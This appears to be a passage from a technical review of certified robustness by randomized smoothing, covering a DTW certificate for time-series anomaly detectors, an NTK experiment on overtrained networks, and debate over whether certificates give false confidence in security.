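For the last case, Liu and colleagues give the certified DTW radius as √(M² + r² − R²) − M, where M is the largest Δᵢ. This radius appears too large. It is correct if the attacker leaves the envelope only at the moment where Δᵢ is largest. An attacker who leaves it slightly at many moments can cause a larger ℓ2 change for the same DTW distance, so the argument supports a radius of only r − R.

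For example, if a series rises steadily from 1 to 50 in 50 steps, with w = 1 and r = 10.6, then M is 1 and R is 7.07, so the published formula gives a radius of 6.96. Adding 1.5 to every value moves the series an ℓ2 distance of 10.61, just outside r, but a DTW distance of only 4.09. A detector that adds up the values could therefore change its decision well inside the stated radius. The corrected radius is 3.53. The correction would make the published radii smaller but would not change which inputs get a certificate, because both formulas are positive only when r exceeds R.

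The certificate also works mainly for quiet series. Liu and colleagues used σ = 0.5, w = 4, 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, so r cannot exceed about 1.23. If a flat series has one spike of height h, the spike affects the envelope at nine time points, so R = 3h. A spike higher than about 0.41 therefore gets no certificate, although a detector might well need to catch it. Across the datasets and detectors, the share of inputs with a certificate ranged from 11% to nearly 100%.

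In a further test, Liu and colleagues attacked COUTA with perturbations of DTW size up to 1. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Dataset | Unsmoothed, no attack | Unsmoothed | Standard smoothing | Smoothing by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

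The last column is the best on all four datasets under attack, and the denoiser that Liu and colleagues include is a more likely cause than the DTW certificate or the median score. The certificate cannot be the cause, because computing it does not change any alarm decision. Using the median score instead of a majority vote should not matter either, because both give the same yes-or-no decision.

The conversion still partly addresses the objection about threat models. It needs no new kind of noise and works with any detector that produces a score. But every other kind of attack would need its own derivation, and the converted radius may be zero.

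### A test of α-smoothing on overtrained networks

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, tested whether smoothing could repair a model that had learned the noise in its training data. They could calculate a network's predictions after any amount of training by using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of how extremely wide neural networks learn.

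Stopping training early provably gives the best possible rate of improvement under attack as data accumulate. If training continues until the network fits every noisy output exactly, the predictions develop sharp spikes at the training points. An attacker can then move an input onto a nearby spike.

The smoothing experiment used three datasets, with 50 to 400 training points:

- One had a single input, and its output followed a sine wave with added noise.
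- Another had five inputs, and its output followed a sine wave of their average, also with added noise.
- The third had ten medical measurements from patients with diabetes, and its output was a measure of how far the disease had progressed.

Hou and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to each test input and applied α-smoothing, discarding the highest and lowest 35% or 49% of the outputs. They measured the worst squared error within a small ℓ2 distance of each test input and averaged these errors. On the dataset with one input variable, the smoothed model's error stayed stable even after very long training. α-smoothing performed poorly on the other two datasets, which they call high-dimensional.

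A likely cause of this result is the distance between training points. With one input and 400 training points spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 80 lie within 0.1 of a typical point, so the noisy copies cover many spikes, whose errors partly cancel out. With five inputs, the noise has a typical length of 0.22, and a ball of that radius contains only about one training point on average, so the noisy copies mostly reflect the error at that point. The ℓ∞ limits do not explain the result, because the attacks were in the ℓ2 norm and five or ten inputs are very few compared with an image.

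The experiment used only one noise level and did not compute certificates, so it does not show how α-smoothing would perform on a well-trained model. But it suggests that smoothing is a poor substitute for avoiding overfitting.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently do more to make models look secure than to make them secure. They are partly concerned about the word "guarantee", which may lead people to stop using other protections without knowing that the guarantee covers only certain perturbations and does not detect attacks.

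They also argue that potential users lack the information to choose a method. Papers rarely compare running time, memory and how easily the work can be split between processors. Most results come from a few standard image collections that may not resemble a user's data. The radius is also hard to interpret, because a radius of 2 could contain many ordinary inputs with different correct answers, or none.

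Certificates can also help attackers, because someone who can see a certified region knows not to search inside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, and treating the certificates as one part of a wider risk assessment.

They consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this, but think the false confidence may outweigh the benefit. The second is that these methods are still research tools for technical users, who should understand the limits. They answer that people without technical training will increasingly rely on the results.

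For regression, combining the certificate with ordinary accuracy tests gives a bound on the error under attack. The error on an attacked input is at most the error on the clean input plus the distance the attack can move the prediction. Suppose a smoothed age model is within five years of the truth on 90% of clean test photographs, and its certificate limits any shift in the prediction to three years either way on 80% of them. At least 70% of the photographs then meet both conditions, and on those no attack in the threat model can make the error larger than eight years, even if the attack goes undetected.

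The objection that publishing certificates helps attackers is also weaker under the usual threat model, in which the attacker knows everything about the model and can compute its certificates without help. Hiding them is useful only against attackers who know less.

This reply still depends on the assumption that the attacker stays within the perturbation limit. For photographs, an ℓ2 limit of 0.36 excludes stickers, haze, one-pixel shifts and faint changes to every value, so Cullen and colleagues' warning is justified. The assumption can be much more realistic for a wind-power model with ten sensor readings, if engineers know how far someone could tamper with each one. With so few inputs, the ℓ2 size of an attack on all of them is at most about three times the largest single change.
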